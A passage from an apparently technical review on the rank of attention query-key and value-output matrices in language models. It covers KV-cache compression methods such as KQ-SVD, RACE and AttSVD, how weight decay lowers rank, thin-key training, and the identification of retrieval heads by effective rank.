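Scoring each singular direction separately also leaves out interactions between directions. Tokens' components along different directions are often correlated, so the contributions of two directions to the attention scores can partly cancel or reinforce each other. *KQ-SVD* (Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2025) avoids this problem by approximating the attention scores directly.

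One method stacks the calibration keys into a matrix K and the queries into a matrix Q, so that K Qᵀ is the table of scores. It then looks for two matrices A and B, each with d_h rows and R columns, that make K A Bᵀ Qᵀ as close to K Qᵀ as possible. The model can then store R numbers per key instead of d_h.

Whatever A and B are, the approximate table has rank at most R, so by the Eckart–Young theorem it can't beat the truncated singular value decomposition of K Qᵀ. Lesens and colleagues show that it can match it. If the columns of Û are the top R left singular vectors of K Qᵀ, the solution is

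A = K⁺ Û and B = Kᵀ Û

where K⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of K. The vectors in Û are combinations of the columns of K, so K K⁺ Û = Û. The approximation is therefore Û Ûᵀ K Qᵀ, which is exactly the truncated decomposition. Computing it doesn't require the full table, because separate decompositions of K and Q reduce the problem to a d_h × d_h matrix.

The usual alternative is to decompose the keys alone and keep the R directions in which they are largest. This can be worse because a direction with large keys contributes little to the scores if the queries are small along it. Suppose a head has two independent coordinates, with keys of sizes 3 and 1 and queries of sizes 1 and 6. The coordinates contribute 3 and 6 to the scores, or 9 and 36 when squared. If only one coordinate is kept, choosing by key size keeps the first and loses 36/45, or 80%, of the squared total. The best choice is the second,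 which loses 20%. Lesens and colleagues prove that compressing the keys alone is never better than their solution, and matches it only when both methods keep the same subspace.

EigenAttention, an earlier method, stacks the queries and keys together and decomposes the result. In the example, the squared sizes are 9 + 1 = 10 and 1 + 36 = 37, so it keeps the correct coordinate. Multiplying all the keys by 10 and dividing all the queries by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, but the squared sizes become about 900 and 100, so the method keeps the wrong coordinate. In Llama-2-7B, this rescaling made EigenAttention's error almost the same as the error from compressing the keys alone, but didn't change KQ-SVD's error.

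The experiments used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, to compute the projections for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. On new C4 text, KQ-SVD had the lowest error in the attention output for all four models. Compressing only the keys gave especially large errors in the two models with grouped-query attention.

However, the method is guaranteed to be "best" only for the table of calibration scores. With 128 sequences stacked together, fewer than 1% of that table's entries pair a query with a key from the same text. The method also leaves the rows uncentred, so it can use a direction to reproduce a constant that has no effect on the softmax output. Even an accurate attention pattern doesn't guarantee good answers. *DimPO* (Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi, 2026) trained fixed projections with several objectives, and the one that reproduced Llama-3.1-8B's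 attention weights most closely did not give the best results on long-context tasks.

### Fixed projections in models with RoPE

A projection applied after RoPE saves memory but not computation, because the queries and keys have already been computed at full size. Making the weight matrices smaller requires reducing the queries and keys before the rotation. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one does this by keeping some of the original coordinates, the results agree with the original rotation only when both coordinates of each rotated pair are kept or both are removed.

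RACE scores each pair by adding the squared sizes of its queries and keys on calibration text, and keeps the pairs with the highest totals. This sum has the same weakness as EigenAttention: it changes if the keys grow and the queries shrink by the same factor. In their tests, Tenison and colleagues still found that it gave lower perplexity than a score based on the product of queries and keys. For values, which RoPE doesn't affect, RACE uses a singular value decomposition.

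The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is the average over 15 tasks. "Thin keys" is a method that narrows the queries and keys but not the values.

| Method | Query-key dimensions | Value dimensions | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 128 | 128 | 10.98 | 67.1% |
| Thin keys | 96 | 128 | 30.55 | 47.0% |
| Thin keys | 64 | 128 | 50.98 | 46.7% |
| EigenAttention | 64 | 128 | 10.04 | 65.8% |
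| RACE | 64 | 128 | 10.92 | 66.1% |
| EigenAttention | 64 | 64 | 21.05 | 51.9% |
| RACE | 64 | 64 | 13.54 | 60.0% |

With RACE, halving the query-key dimensions lowers accuracy by one point, and halving the value dimensions as well lowers it by another six. This is some of the clearest evidence that heads need more of their rank for values than for queries and keys.

RACE and EigenAttention do far better than thin keys with the same number of query-key dimensions, so the thin-keys rows don't show that Qwen2.5-7B needs nearly all of its dimensions. Thin keys probably fails because of which dimensions it removes. According to Tenison and colleagues' classification, it doesn't preserve the rotation pairs or choose dimensions from queries and keys jointly. It also seems to have had no retraining, whereas RACE was retrained on a million tokens. The result doesn't apply to models trained with thin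 keys from the start.

Retraining accounts for little of RACE's success at moderate compression. Tenison and colleagues report that it makes a modest difference when the model keeps at least 75% of its stored keys and values, as the version with 64 query-key and 128 value dimensions does, but a large difference at 50%. The perplexities call for some caution, because removing half the query-key dimensions with EigenAttention, apparently without retraining, gives a perplexity 9% lower than the original model's. Accuracy is the safer guide, since it falls as expected.

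Head width also affects how many dimensions a model can lose. Tenison and colleagues trained three models with about 245 million parameters each, dividing the same total width into 4, 8 or 16 heads. When they removed the same large share of dimensions from each model, perplexity rose least in the one with four wide heads. They attribute this to a wide head having more pairs to choose from. The result would also fit the view that the number of directions a head needs does not grow in proportion to its width.

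Lanz and colleagues tested a stricter restriction. They kept the model frozen and trained one linear map per layer to reduce every query and key from 128 dimensions to 64. They trained the maps to preserve the order and weight of the most-attended keys. All the heads in a layer apparently share one map, so each head loses the same 64 dimensions of its internal coordinates.

Llama-3.1-8B scores 95.0 on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 4,000 tokens. Applying the maps to the last half of the layers lowers the score to 90.5, and applying them to 62.5% of the layers lowers it to 52.4. For some models, compression lowers the score more when inputs are longer. When the maps are applied to half the layers of Qwen3-4B, the score falls from 93.8 to 78.6 at 4,000 tokens and from 93.2 to 62.9 at 8,000. The maps were trained on 4,000-token passages, so the larger drop at 8,000 could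 come from either the unfamiliar length or a real need for more directions.

### Fixed projections against projections for each prompt

A single fixed projection can work for most real texts if G is uneven in much the same way across them, because the projection has to suit only the values of G that real texts produce. Lee concludes from the flat QK spectra that compression has to adapt to each text, but this follows only if the input can be anything, in which case some input will always use the deleted directions.

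Moderate compression with one fixed choice of directions works in practice on Qwen2.5-7B. RACE and EigenAttention each halve the query-key dimensions this way and lose 1.0 and 1.3 points of accuracy, respectively. It would be hard to predict such small losses from the QK spectra of Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller related model.

Some evidence also suggests that different texts share many of their important directions. *SVD-Attention* reports the same F1 for MiniLM with one calibration example as with 256, even when the threshold allows heavy cuts. RACE does best with calibration text similar to the test text, but using other text usually changes results by less than 6%. The choice of calibration data should matter much more if every text needed its own directions. However, both methods choose only from a fixed list of singular directions or rotation pairs, so they could miss finer differences between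 texts.

One can make a more direct comparison by computing a new projection for each prompt. *AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) does this for the keys by minimizing the same score error as KQ-SVD, but with the prompt's own queries instead of calibration queries. It multiplies the keys by the square root of QᵀQ, truncates the singular value decomposition of the result, and undoes the multiplication. For values, it gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention.

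The two methods were compared on Llama-3.1-8B, using nine long-context tasks from LongBench. Both compress keys and values to the same size. OjaKV, the third method, starts from a calibrated projection and updates that projection as the model processes the text.

| Method | Projection | Score at 102 of 128 dimensions | Score at 77 of 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | None | 48.5 | 48.5 |
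| AttSVD | New for each prompt | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| KQ-SVD | Fixed | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| OjaKV | Updated during the text | 42.9 | 30.5 |

Fitting the projection to the prompt seems to help, and the advantage over KQ-SVD grows from 1.1 to 2.6 points as compression increases. Lee's account predicts this, although the fixed projection still keeps 93% of the original score. The advantage also depends on the task. At 77 dimensions, AttSVD scores 5.3 points higher than KQ-SVD on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but 1.8 points lower on TREC, a question-classification task.

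AttSVD and KQ-SVD compress the values differently, which may explain part of the gap. This part of the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of adapting the query-key projection. AttSVD also stores the most recent prompt tokens exactly, which may also contribute. In a separate test on Phi-4 with 64 dimensions, increasing the number of exact recent tokens from 16 to 64 raised the share of good answers from 56.0% to 62.5%, though the two figures come from different runs.

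OjaKV's results show that adapting to the text is not enough by itself. Abdali and colleagues also tried fitting a projection to each prompt's keys and values without weighting them by queries or attention. In Qwen3-8B with 64 dimensions, this lowered the LongBench score from 51.8 to 43.3, while the weighted version kept it at 51.8. Choosing directions by their effect on attention can therefore matter at least as much as choosing them anew for each prompt.

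AttSVD can also set ranks automatically. Preserving 99.7% of the squared total of the weighted matrices in Phi-4 took about 65 of 128 dimensions for keys and 127 for values. By default, every head in a layer gets the rank of the head that needs the most dimensions, so a typical head probably needs fewer. Even for a single prompt, a standard this strict requires many more directions than the 10 or 11 that hold 90% of the squared scores.

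Lower ranks are easier to use when the scores are used only to identify relevant tokens. In *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compute small factors of each prompt's queries and keys and use them to estimate which tokens are relevant. The model then computes exact attention over the selected tokens and the most recent ones. An error in an approximate score affects the output only if it changes which tokens the model selects, so good results with this method don't show that the same low rank could replace the full queries and keys.

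Lee may still be right about much smaller ranks. Lanz and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far their fixed maps for Llama-3.1-8B shifted the attention weights. With the objective that matches the weights most closely, the average divergence was 0.26 at 64 dimensions, 0.59 at 32 and 0.92 at 16. Separate maps for each head might do better. The comparison between AttSVD and KQ-SVD goes no lower than 77 dimensions, so it doesn't show whether projections fitted to each prompt would still work at 16.

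## Experiments that change rank during training

Experiments that change rank during training can show whether a model trained with less rank would perform just as well, which truncating a finished model can't show. Some vary weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights during training, and measure the resulting rank. Others use an architecture that caps the rank at a lower value and compare how well the trained models perform.

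### Why weight decay lowers rank

Textbook weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this penalty favours low rank when two weight matrices affect the loss only through their product, as is the case for query and key weights and for value and output weights.

Write the product as M = ABᵀ. For the QK matrix, A is W_Qᵀ and B is W_Kᵀ. For the OV matrix, A is W_O and B is W_Vᵀ. If ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, the singular values of M satisfy

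σ₁ + σ₂ + … ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. Both become equalities when AᵀA = BᵀB, and training with weight decay leads to that condition. Let −G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Wherever training converges, λA = GB and λB = GᵀA, so λAᵀA and λBᵀB both equal AᵀGB. At such a point, the penalty on the two factors is λ times the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values.

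Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima of the two penalized losses match, provided the nuclear-norm version has the same limit on rank. They also prove that under idealized gradient descent the difference between AᵀA and BᵀB shrinks exponentially, so the penalty starts to act on the singular values long before training ends.

Their linear example shows the effect of this pressure. Two 5 × 5 matrices are trained so that their product matches a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the loss is half the squared error plus the penalty. In a direction with target value s, the product's singular value settles at the σ that minimizes ½(s − σ)² + λσ, which is s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s. For a single matrix under the same decay, σ instead minimizes ½(s − σ)² + ½λσ², which gives s/(1 + λ). The table uses λ = 0.3.

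| Target | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

Weight decay on a single matrix shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, which leaves every measure of effective rank unchanged. When decay is applied to two factors instead, it subtracts the same amount from each singular value of their product. This eliminates the weakest direction and lowers the stable rank of the rest from 2.2 to 1.7.

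Theoretical studies often simplify attention by replacing the two factors with one matrix, which can remove the pressure towards low rank. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) examines this simplification in a Bayesian setting, where weight decay becomes a probability distribution over weights. It finds that using one matrix is harmless only when the head dimension is much larger than the residual stream width, but in real heads the head dimension is much smaller. The paper also cites a proof that training separate query and key matrices in one-layer softmax attention favours a small nuclear norm even without weight decay.

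Most language models are trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly and divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a resting point of AdamW matches that of an ordinary penalty with a strength of about λε, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the settings of their own language models, this strength is about one billionth, which is far too weak to matter. But real training never comes to rest because gradients keep fluctuating from batch to batch, and the size of these fluctuations takes the place of ε. The effective penalty is then much stronger, but it differs from weight to weight, so the exact result no longer applies and the case for real models depends on measurements.

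### Rank and perplexity under different amounts of decay

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on the Pile, varying weight decay on the attention weights separately from weight decay on the other weights. As attention weight decay rose, the pseudo-ranks of both the QK and the OV products fell in each of the three layers they plot. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the pseudo-ranks averaged over all heads and layers also fell. In both kinds of model, a decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, gave noticeably lower pseudo-ranks than no decay.

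Perplexity hardly moved. The table gives test results after 10 billion tokens, with standard errors of at most 0.03.

| Attention decay | MLP decay 0 | MLP decay 0.1 | MLP decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.72 | 11.63 |
| 0.1 | 11.92 | 11.67 | 11.52 |
| 0.25 | 12.02 | 11.70 | 11.58 |

Attention decay of 0.1 is the best setting in every column, but it beats no decay by at most 1%. Decay on the MLP weights has an effect several times as large. According to the abstract, low rank in attention can damage language models, but in this table raising attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 worsens results by between 0.03 and 0.10.

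These models lost some rank with almost no loss in performance, whereas deleting the eight weakest directions of every head in the trained GPT-2 XL raised perplexity by 7.5%. Training under the penalty can shift useful computation into the remaining directions. The comparison is loose, though, because the pseudo-rank can fall substantially when only the smallest singular values shrink.

The evidence from LLaMA 2 is consistent with weight decay lowering rank but doesn't establish it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that rows of W_Q mostly have the same length as the corresponding rows of W_K, and that the nuclear norm of each product almost equals its upper bound, ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). The factors are therefore close to balanced, but balanced factors can have a product with any spectrum, including a flat one. Balance also isn't clear evidence of weight decay. For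 untrained Gaussian matrices of this shape and equal scale, the nuclear norm of the product is already within about 1% of the bound. And by Kobayashi and colleagues' equations, idealized gradient descent without decay keeps AᵀA − BᵀB constant, so factors that start balanced stay balanced. Showing that decay lowered LLaMA 2's rank would require a second model trained without decay.

For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Tessa Han and colleagues trained models with different amounts of weight decay, from 0 to 1.0 in OLMo-2-1B and from 0 to 10 in two smaller Llama-2-style models. More decay meant lower rank, but the two products responded very differently. In OLMo-2-1B, a decay of 1.0 cut the pseudo-rank of the QK matrices roughly in half and left the OV matrices close to full rank. In the Llama-2-style models, the OV rank barely changed up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed,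 and performance dropped sharply at about the same point.

The theory treats the two products identically, so it doesn't explain this difference. In the linear example, directions survive if they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. By that logic, the loss depends on more OV directions than QK directions. This would agree with the truncation experiments, in which value dimensions were harder to remove than query-key dimensions.

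Han and colleagues found nearly full rank at the usual weight decay of 0.1, while Kobayashi and colleagues found a visible reduction at the same value. Part of the reason may be that weight decay shrank the weights more in total in the second case. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the weight decay and the learning rate at every step, and Kobayashi and colleagues used more steps and a higher learning rate. A weight with no gradient would lose over 99% of its size under the published schedule for Kobayashi and colleagues' run, and about 27% under the one for the OLMo-2-1B run with 30 billion tokens.

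This can't be the whole explanation, because the public version of OLMo-2-1B trained about 144 times as long and still has nearly full rank. A version trained seven times as long has lower rank than either. Han and colleagues suspect that its different learning-rate schedule is responsible. The decay setting alone evidently doesn't determine the final rank.

### Lower rank and easier fine-tuning

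Han and colleagues mainly studied plasticity, meaning how well a pretrained model learns new tasks. They fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. The best pretraining weight decay for the reasoning tasks was 1.0 in the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 in those trained on 140, both well above the usual 0.1.

More weight decay could help fine-tuning even when it made the pretrained model worse. In the OLMo-2 models with 140 tokens per parameter, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 1.0 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and then to 2.706. Yet after fine-tuning, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the one trained with 0.1.

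Han and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of weight decay on fine-tuning. One is that decay lowers the rank of the QK matrix, and they conjecture that a matrix with fewer strong directions is less likely to fit noise in the pretraining data. The other two are that more decay made sentiment and topic easier to read from the model's internal vectors with a linear classifier, and that it narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. They acknowledge that all three explanations are correlational. Only the effect of decay on fine-tuning is causal, since decay was the only setting that differed between the models.

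Smaller weights are another possible cause. At a given learning rate, fine-tuning changes small weights by a larger proportion, so a model with more pretraining decay might adapt faster. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by trying three fine-tuning learning rates, along with different batch sizes and fine-tuning decays. More pretraining decay remained better throughout.

Raising weight decay on the attention weights alone, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would narrow down the cause. If fine-tuning improved as much as before, the benefit would have to come from attention, though not necessarily from its rank. A more direct test would hold weight decay at 0.1 and halve the query-key dimension. If low rank makes a model adaptable, the resulting model should also be easier to fine-tune.

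### Which directions survive training

The linear example leaves out noise. With limited data, a head also picks up directions that reflect accidents of the sample. The single-head theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues includes this effect. When the matrices are large, the trained QK matrix has the same spectrum as

η [S₀ + δZ − εI]₊

Here S₀ is the matrix that generated the training data, Z is a symmetric random matrix, I is the identity matrix and η is a scale factor. The brackets set negative eigenvalues to zero. The noise level δ reflects the limited amount of data, and the threshold ε reflects the weight decay. As in the linear example, training subtracts a fixed amount from each direction and deletes those that fall below zero, but here noise has already distorted the target.

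If S₀ has only a few strong directions, then before the subtraction they appear as outliers from a bulk of noise eigenvalues between −2δ and 2δ. A threshold above 2δ removes the whole bulk, while a lower one leaves part of it, which makes the matrix look higher-rank without adding anything useful. More data lets weaker directions of S₀ emerge from the bulk, so a head's final rank depends on the amount of data as well as the decay and the task.

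Low-rank pressure helps in this model when the target has low rank. A head with factored weights can then learn a target of rank p₀ from a number of examples proportional to d × p₀, while a head that learns the product as one matrix needs a number proportional to d². With d = 4,096 and p₀ = 10, the second head needs about 400 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

According to the theory, a limit on rank also leaves the training and test errors exactly the same if it is at least as large as the number of directions that would survive without it. For example, a head dimension of 128 would not change these errors if the head ends up with 70 directions.

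Boncoraglio and colleagues interpret the bulk mainly as noise, but the deletion experiments on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL suggest that weak directions in trained models are often useful. Their theory also assumes random input with no preferred directions, which is very different from the uneven residual stream of a language model. Many of its numerical tests use sequences of only two tokens.

### The head dimension as a bottleneck

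Designers usually divide a model's width among its heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove that this narrowing can limit which attention weights a head can produce. If the head dimension is at least the number of tokens in the text, suitable query and key weights can turn any linearly independent token vectors into any table of positive attention weights. If the head dimension is smaller, some tables are impossible.

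Attention weights determine the scores, apart from a constant added to each row. If each of n tokens gives 99% of its attention to itself and splits the rest evenly among the other tokens, the score matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix plus those row constants, so its rank is at least n − 1. A head with 64 dimensions therefore can't produce this exact pattern for 1,000 tokens.

However, a head with only two dimensions can in principle come very close to an exact pattern. If the n keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each token's query points in the direction of its own key, every token scores highest with itself, and longer queries sharpen the attention as much as desired. Putting 99% of a token's attention on itself takes a score of about 70 with 16 tokens but about 270,000 with 1,000 tokens. Extra dimensions let a head separate many keys with scores of reasonable size. The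 theorem therefore strictly limits exact patterns, but it is a poor guide to how many dimensions a useful head needs.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that a 24-layer BERT model with a width of 1,024 gets worse beyond eight heads, when the head dimension falls below 128. They recommend setting the head dimension to the input length, regardless of the width or number of heads. On language modelling, sentence-pair classification and question answering, models with a fixed head dimension improved more reliably with size and could use a smaller width.

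That recommendation suited the short inputs of 2020. Current models still have head dimensions of 64 or 128 but accept texts of 100,000 tokens or more, so being unable to produce every possible attention pattern isn't what limits them.

### Training with thin keys

Yao and Wang (2026), in *Thin Keys, Full Values*, tested much smaller limits. They trained models from scratch with fewer query and key dimensions but the usual number of value dimensions. This caps the rank of every QK matrix without restricting the OV matrices.

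Simple tasks need very few query-key dimensions. A small model with four heads per layer needed only one per head to copy the token eight places back with 100% accuracy. When the model had to look up one of eight random key-value pairs by its content, it reached 65.2% accuracy with one dimension per head and 100% with two, although models with more dimensions learned faster.

Language modeling needs a higher rank. The table shows how much each model's perplexity rose relative to its full-width version on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. The smaller model has about 10 million parameters, and the larger, which follows the LLaMA design, has about 100 million.

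| Query-key dimensions per head | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | Full width |
| 32 | Full width | +0.7% |
| 16 | +2.1% | +4.3% |
| 8 | +4.3% | +7.2% |
| 4 | +7.6% | +11.0% |

These models are usable even with four dimensions per head, so most of attention's contribution to perplexity requires very few QK directions. But every further cut makes the model worse, and there is no width above which extra dimensions stop helping.

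Yao and Wang argue that a head needs about log₂ N dimensions to tell N patterns apart, and that language involves about 256 patterns per head, so it needs eight dimensions. The table doesn't support this, because the larger model loses performance even at 16. They inferred the figure of 256 from a run in which eight dimensions seemed to be enough, so it isn't independent evidence. That run used WikiText-2, which has only about two million tokens, and the model overfitted so badly that halving the dimensions improved its perplexity by 1.2%. Yao and Wang warn that overfitting can hide the performance lost with thin keys.

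Narrower queries and keys also reduce the model's parameter count, which could explain part of the loss. A comparison with grouped-query attention suggests that the reduced parameter count is a minor factor. All the models below follow the larger model's design.

| Design | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 101.7 million | 23.07 |
| Pairs of heads share keys and values | 94.6 million | 23.15 |
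| 32 query-key dimensions per head | 94.6 million | 23.22 |
| Groups of three heads share keys and values | 92.3 million | 23.32 |
| 16 query-key dimensions per head | 91.1 million | 24.09 |

The last two models are nearly the same size, but the one with narrow heads has 3.3% higher perplexity. Limiting each head to 16 query-key directions raises perplexity more than making it share all its keys and values with two neighbouring heads.

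In a seven-billion-parameter model, cutting the query-key dimensions to a quarter of the usual number did not raise perplexity, which was 9.2 after 20 billion tokens, against 9.3 for the full version. If the full version's heads have the usual 128 dimensions, a quarter is 32, which also raised perplexity very little in the 100-million-parameter model. Yao and Wang caution that 20 billion tokens is only about three per parameter and that a modest increase might appear with longer training. The theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues gives a reason to expect one, since more data lets a head learn weaker directions. But the 100-million-parameter model saw only about five tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and its perplexity was still 4.3% worse at a quarter width. The number of dimensions left may therefore matter more than the fraction removed.

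Perplexity may not reflect all of the damage. Yao and Wang also cut the keys of the already trained Mistral-7B to 32 dimensions per head and fine-tuned its queries and keys on 10 million tokens of web text. The model then solved 22.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, against 30.6% for an uncut model with the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems nearly closed the gap, to 52.0% against 53.7%. The smaller rank was evidently enough for the task, but fine-tuning on general text did not recover the skill well.

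### Low-rank differences between heads

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* places the limit elsewhere. All the heads in a layer share one full-size key matrix, and each adds its own low-rank correction:

key matrix of head h = shared matrix + correction of rank r

Values work the same way, and every head keeps its own full-size query matrix. In the tested models, r is 36 to 43% of the head dimension. The design restricts only how much the heads can differ. A head's QK and OV products can still reach the full rank of d_h because the shared part has no limit on its rank.

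The table gives the test loss for this design, standard attention, and a version in which all heads share one set of keys and values without corrections. The smallest models were trained on 100 billion tokens and the others on 50 billion.

| Parameters | Standard | Fully shared | Shared with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 2.903 | 2.929 | 2.893 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.530 | 2.573 | 2.509 |
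| 2.5 billion | 2.389 | 2.408 | 2.376 |
| 6.3 billion | 2.319 | 2.304 | 2.288 |

The models with corrections have the lowest loss at every size, although they store only about half as many numbers per token as standard attention. At 6.3 billion parameters, their perplexity is about 3% lower than that of standard attention. Full sharing is worse than standard attention at three sizes but better at the largest, so differences of one or two hundredths in loss may be partly chance.

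Heads evidently don't need fully separate keys and values, which agrees with the earlier finding that BERT's heads can share a list of directions. Despite the design's name, these results are not evidence that low-rank QK matrices are sufficient. Testing that would require limiting the rank of the shared matrix as well.

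## Which kinds of head have low rank

Most of the ranks given so far are medians or averages over a whole model. Heads within a model differ, and two studies link these differences to where heads attend. One uses the heads' weights and finds that heads with low rank attend further back in the text. The other uses queries and keys computed on real text and finds very low rank in heads that attend at a fixed distance, for example always to the previous token.

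### Heads that look far back

Yang and colleagues wanted to predict from the weights alone which heads need access to all of a long text. Retrieval heads need it because they look up relevant tokens anywhere in the text. Streaming heads attend mainly to the first and most recent tokens, so discarding their keys and values for the tokens in between saves memory. Other methods distinguish the two by running text through the model or by training a gate for each head. Yang and colleagues' August 2026 method, Autonomy-of-Heads, sorts the heads within each layer by the entropy effective rank of their QK matrices and treats those with the lowest rank as retrieval heads.

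In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a lower effective rank tend to attend further back, and the same relation holds within layers in Qwen3-8B. The heads that attend far back in Qwen2.5-7B stay largely the same for texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found that the retrieval scores of heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models barely change from one document to another. If a head's role depends so little on the text, the weights should contain some sign of that role.

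To test the ranking, Yang and colleagues turned some of Llama-3.1-8B's heads into streaming heads, which could attend only to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. They then asked the model to repeat a passkey hidden in texts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy changed little when they restricted the highest-rank heads first, but it collapsed quickly when they started with the lowest-rank heads. A random order gave results in between.

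They then restricted half of the heads and ran LongBench, a set of 21 long-context tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Heads with full access | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
| Half with the lowest rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| Random half | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| Half with the highest rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

The ranking carries information, since reversing it gives worse results than choosing at random in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking also beats DuoAttention, which trains a gate for each head and scores 45.81 with the same memory.

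The effect of restricting low-rank heads depends on the task. On LongBench's synthetic tasks, such as finding the passage that matches a summary, restricting the half of the heads with the lowest rank lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.43 with full attention to 8.84. On code completion, which relies more on nearby lines, the score falls only from 52.79 to 47.84.

These models use grouped-query attention, so the method has to keep or restrict whole groups of heads. It averages the effective ranks of the query heads in each group. Using the lowest rank in the group instead gives almost the same LongBench score for Llama-3.1-8B (47.60), but using the highest rank reduces the score to 45.82. Qwen2.5-7B has only four groups per layer, and the method keeps two of them. That coarse choice may be one reason this model loses the most.

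RoPE barely affects the ranking of heads by effective rank. Yang and colleagues recomputed the effective ranks with the rotation included, averaging over distances of up to 128,000 tokens. Within layers, the correlation between the two orderings averaged at least 0.984 in each of the three models, where 1 means an identical order. With the new ranking, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.58 on LongBench. The unrotated product is therefore good enough for comparing heads, although the rotation could raise or lower the ranks of all heads together.

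### How low "low" is

Yang and colleagues plot the effective ranks without giving numerical values, but Lee's threshold ranks allow a rough estimate. A spectrum that matches the median figures for LLaMA-3.2-3B has an entropy effective rank of about 110 out of 128, compared with about 127 for a random head. Zhang's medians for Llama-3.1-8B are close to those for the 3B model, so a typical head in the 8B model probably also has an effective rank of around 110.

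In the LongBench test, half the heads in each layer count as low-rank, so the cutoff is probably close to 110 there too. "Low" is relative to the other heads in the layer, so a head with an effective rank of 100 could qualify. Most of these heads have an effective rank well above 10.

The test is also lenient. *Full Attention Strikes Back* found that heads with strong retrieval ability are few and mostly in later layers. A ranking that keeps half the heads in each layer can therefore misplace many others and still pass, as long as it keeps those few.

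Llama-3.1-8B's score on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, falls from 43.34 with half of its heads restricted to 39.20 with three quarters restricted and 13.53 with all restricted. The quarter of heads with the lowest rank evidently handles most of the long-range processing for this task.

### Whether low rank is the reason

The restriction test limits where heads can attend without changing their rank. It shows that low-rank heads matter for retrieval, but not that low rank makes them good at it or that they rely on only a few directions. A more direct test would delete these heads' weak directions without limiting where they can attend. If a few strong directions are enough for retrieval, the model should still find the passkey.

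Yang and colleagues' comparison of measures gives a reason for doubt. They sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by several measures and again kept half. The Frobenius norm in the table is the square root of the sum of squared singular values, so it measures a QK matrix's overall strength, not its rank.

| Measure used to choose heads | All 21 tasks | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy effective rank | 47.55 | 64.95 |
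| Frobenius norm | 40.05 | 64.20 |
| Largest singular value | 39.59 | 42.99 |
| Stable rank | 32.46 | 22.22 |
| Random choice | 30.89 | 31.83 |

On the synthetic tasks, which test retrieval most directly, choosing the strongest heads works about as well as choosing those with the lowest effective rank. This may be because heads that pick out single tokens from long texts need large scores, which a QK matrix with large singular values can produce. For a head to give one token 90% of its attention when all the other tokens have equal scores, that token's score must exceed the others by about 8.1 if there are 384 tokens and by 12.6 if there are 32,000.

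The poor result for stable rank is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' explanation that a few dominant directions drive a retrieval head. Stable rank measures the dominance of the top direction more directly than any other measure in the table, but it does hardly better than chance overall and worse than chance on the synthetic tasks.

Stable rank and effective rank can order heads differently because they respond to different parts of the spectrum. The earlier example of a head with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1 has a stable rank of 1.63 and an effective rank of 53.3. A head with 32 equal singular values and 32 zeros has a rank of 32 by both measures, so its effective rank is lower than the first head's but its stable rank is higher. Retrieval heads may therefore stand out because many of their directions are weak, rather than because a few are very strong.

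Bento's work on RoPE suggests why a retrieval head might have many weak directions. If M(Δ) is a head's QK matrix at distance Δ, Bento defines

ρ = average over Δ of ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. A ρ of zero means that the head's scores do not depend on distance at any of these values. Like the effective rank, ρ requires only the weights.

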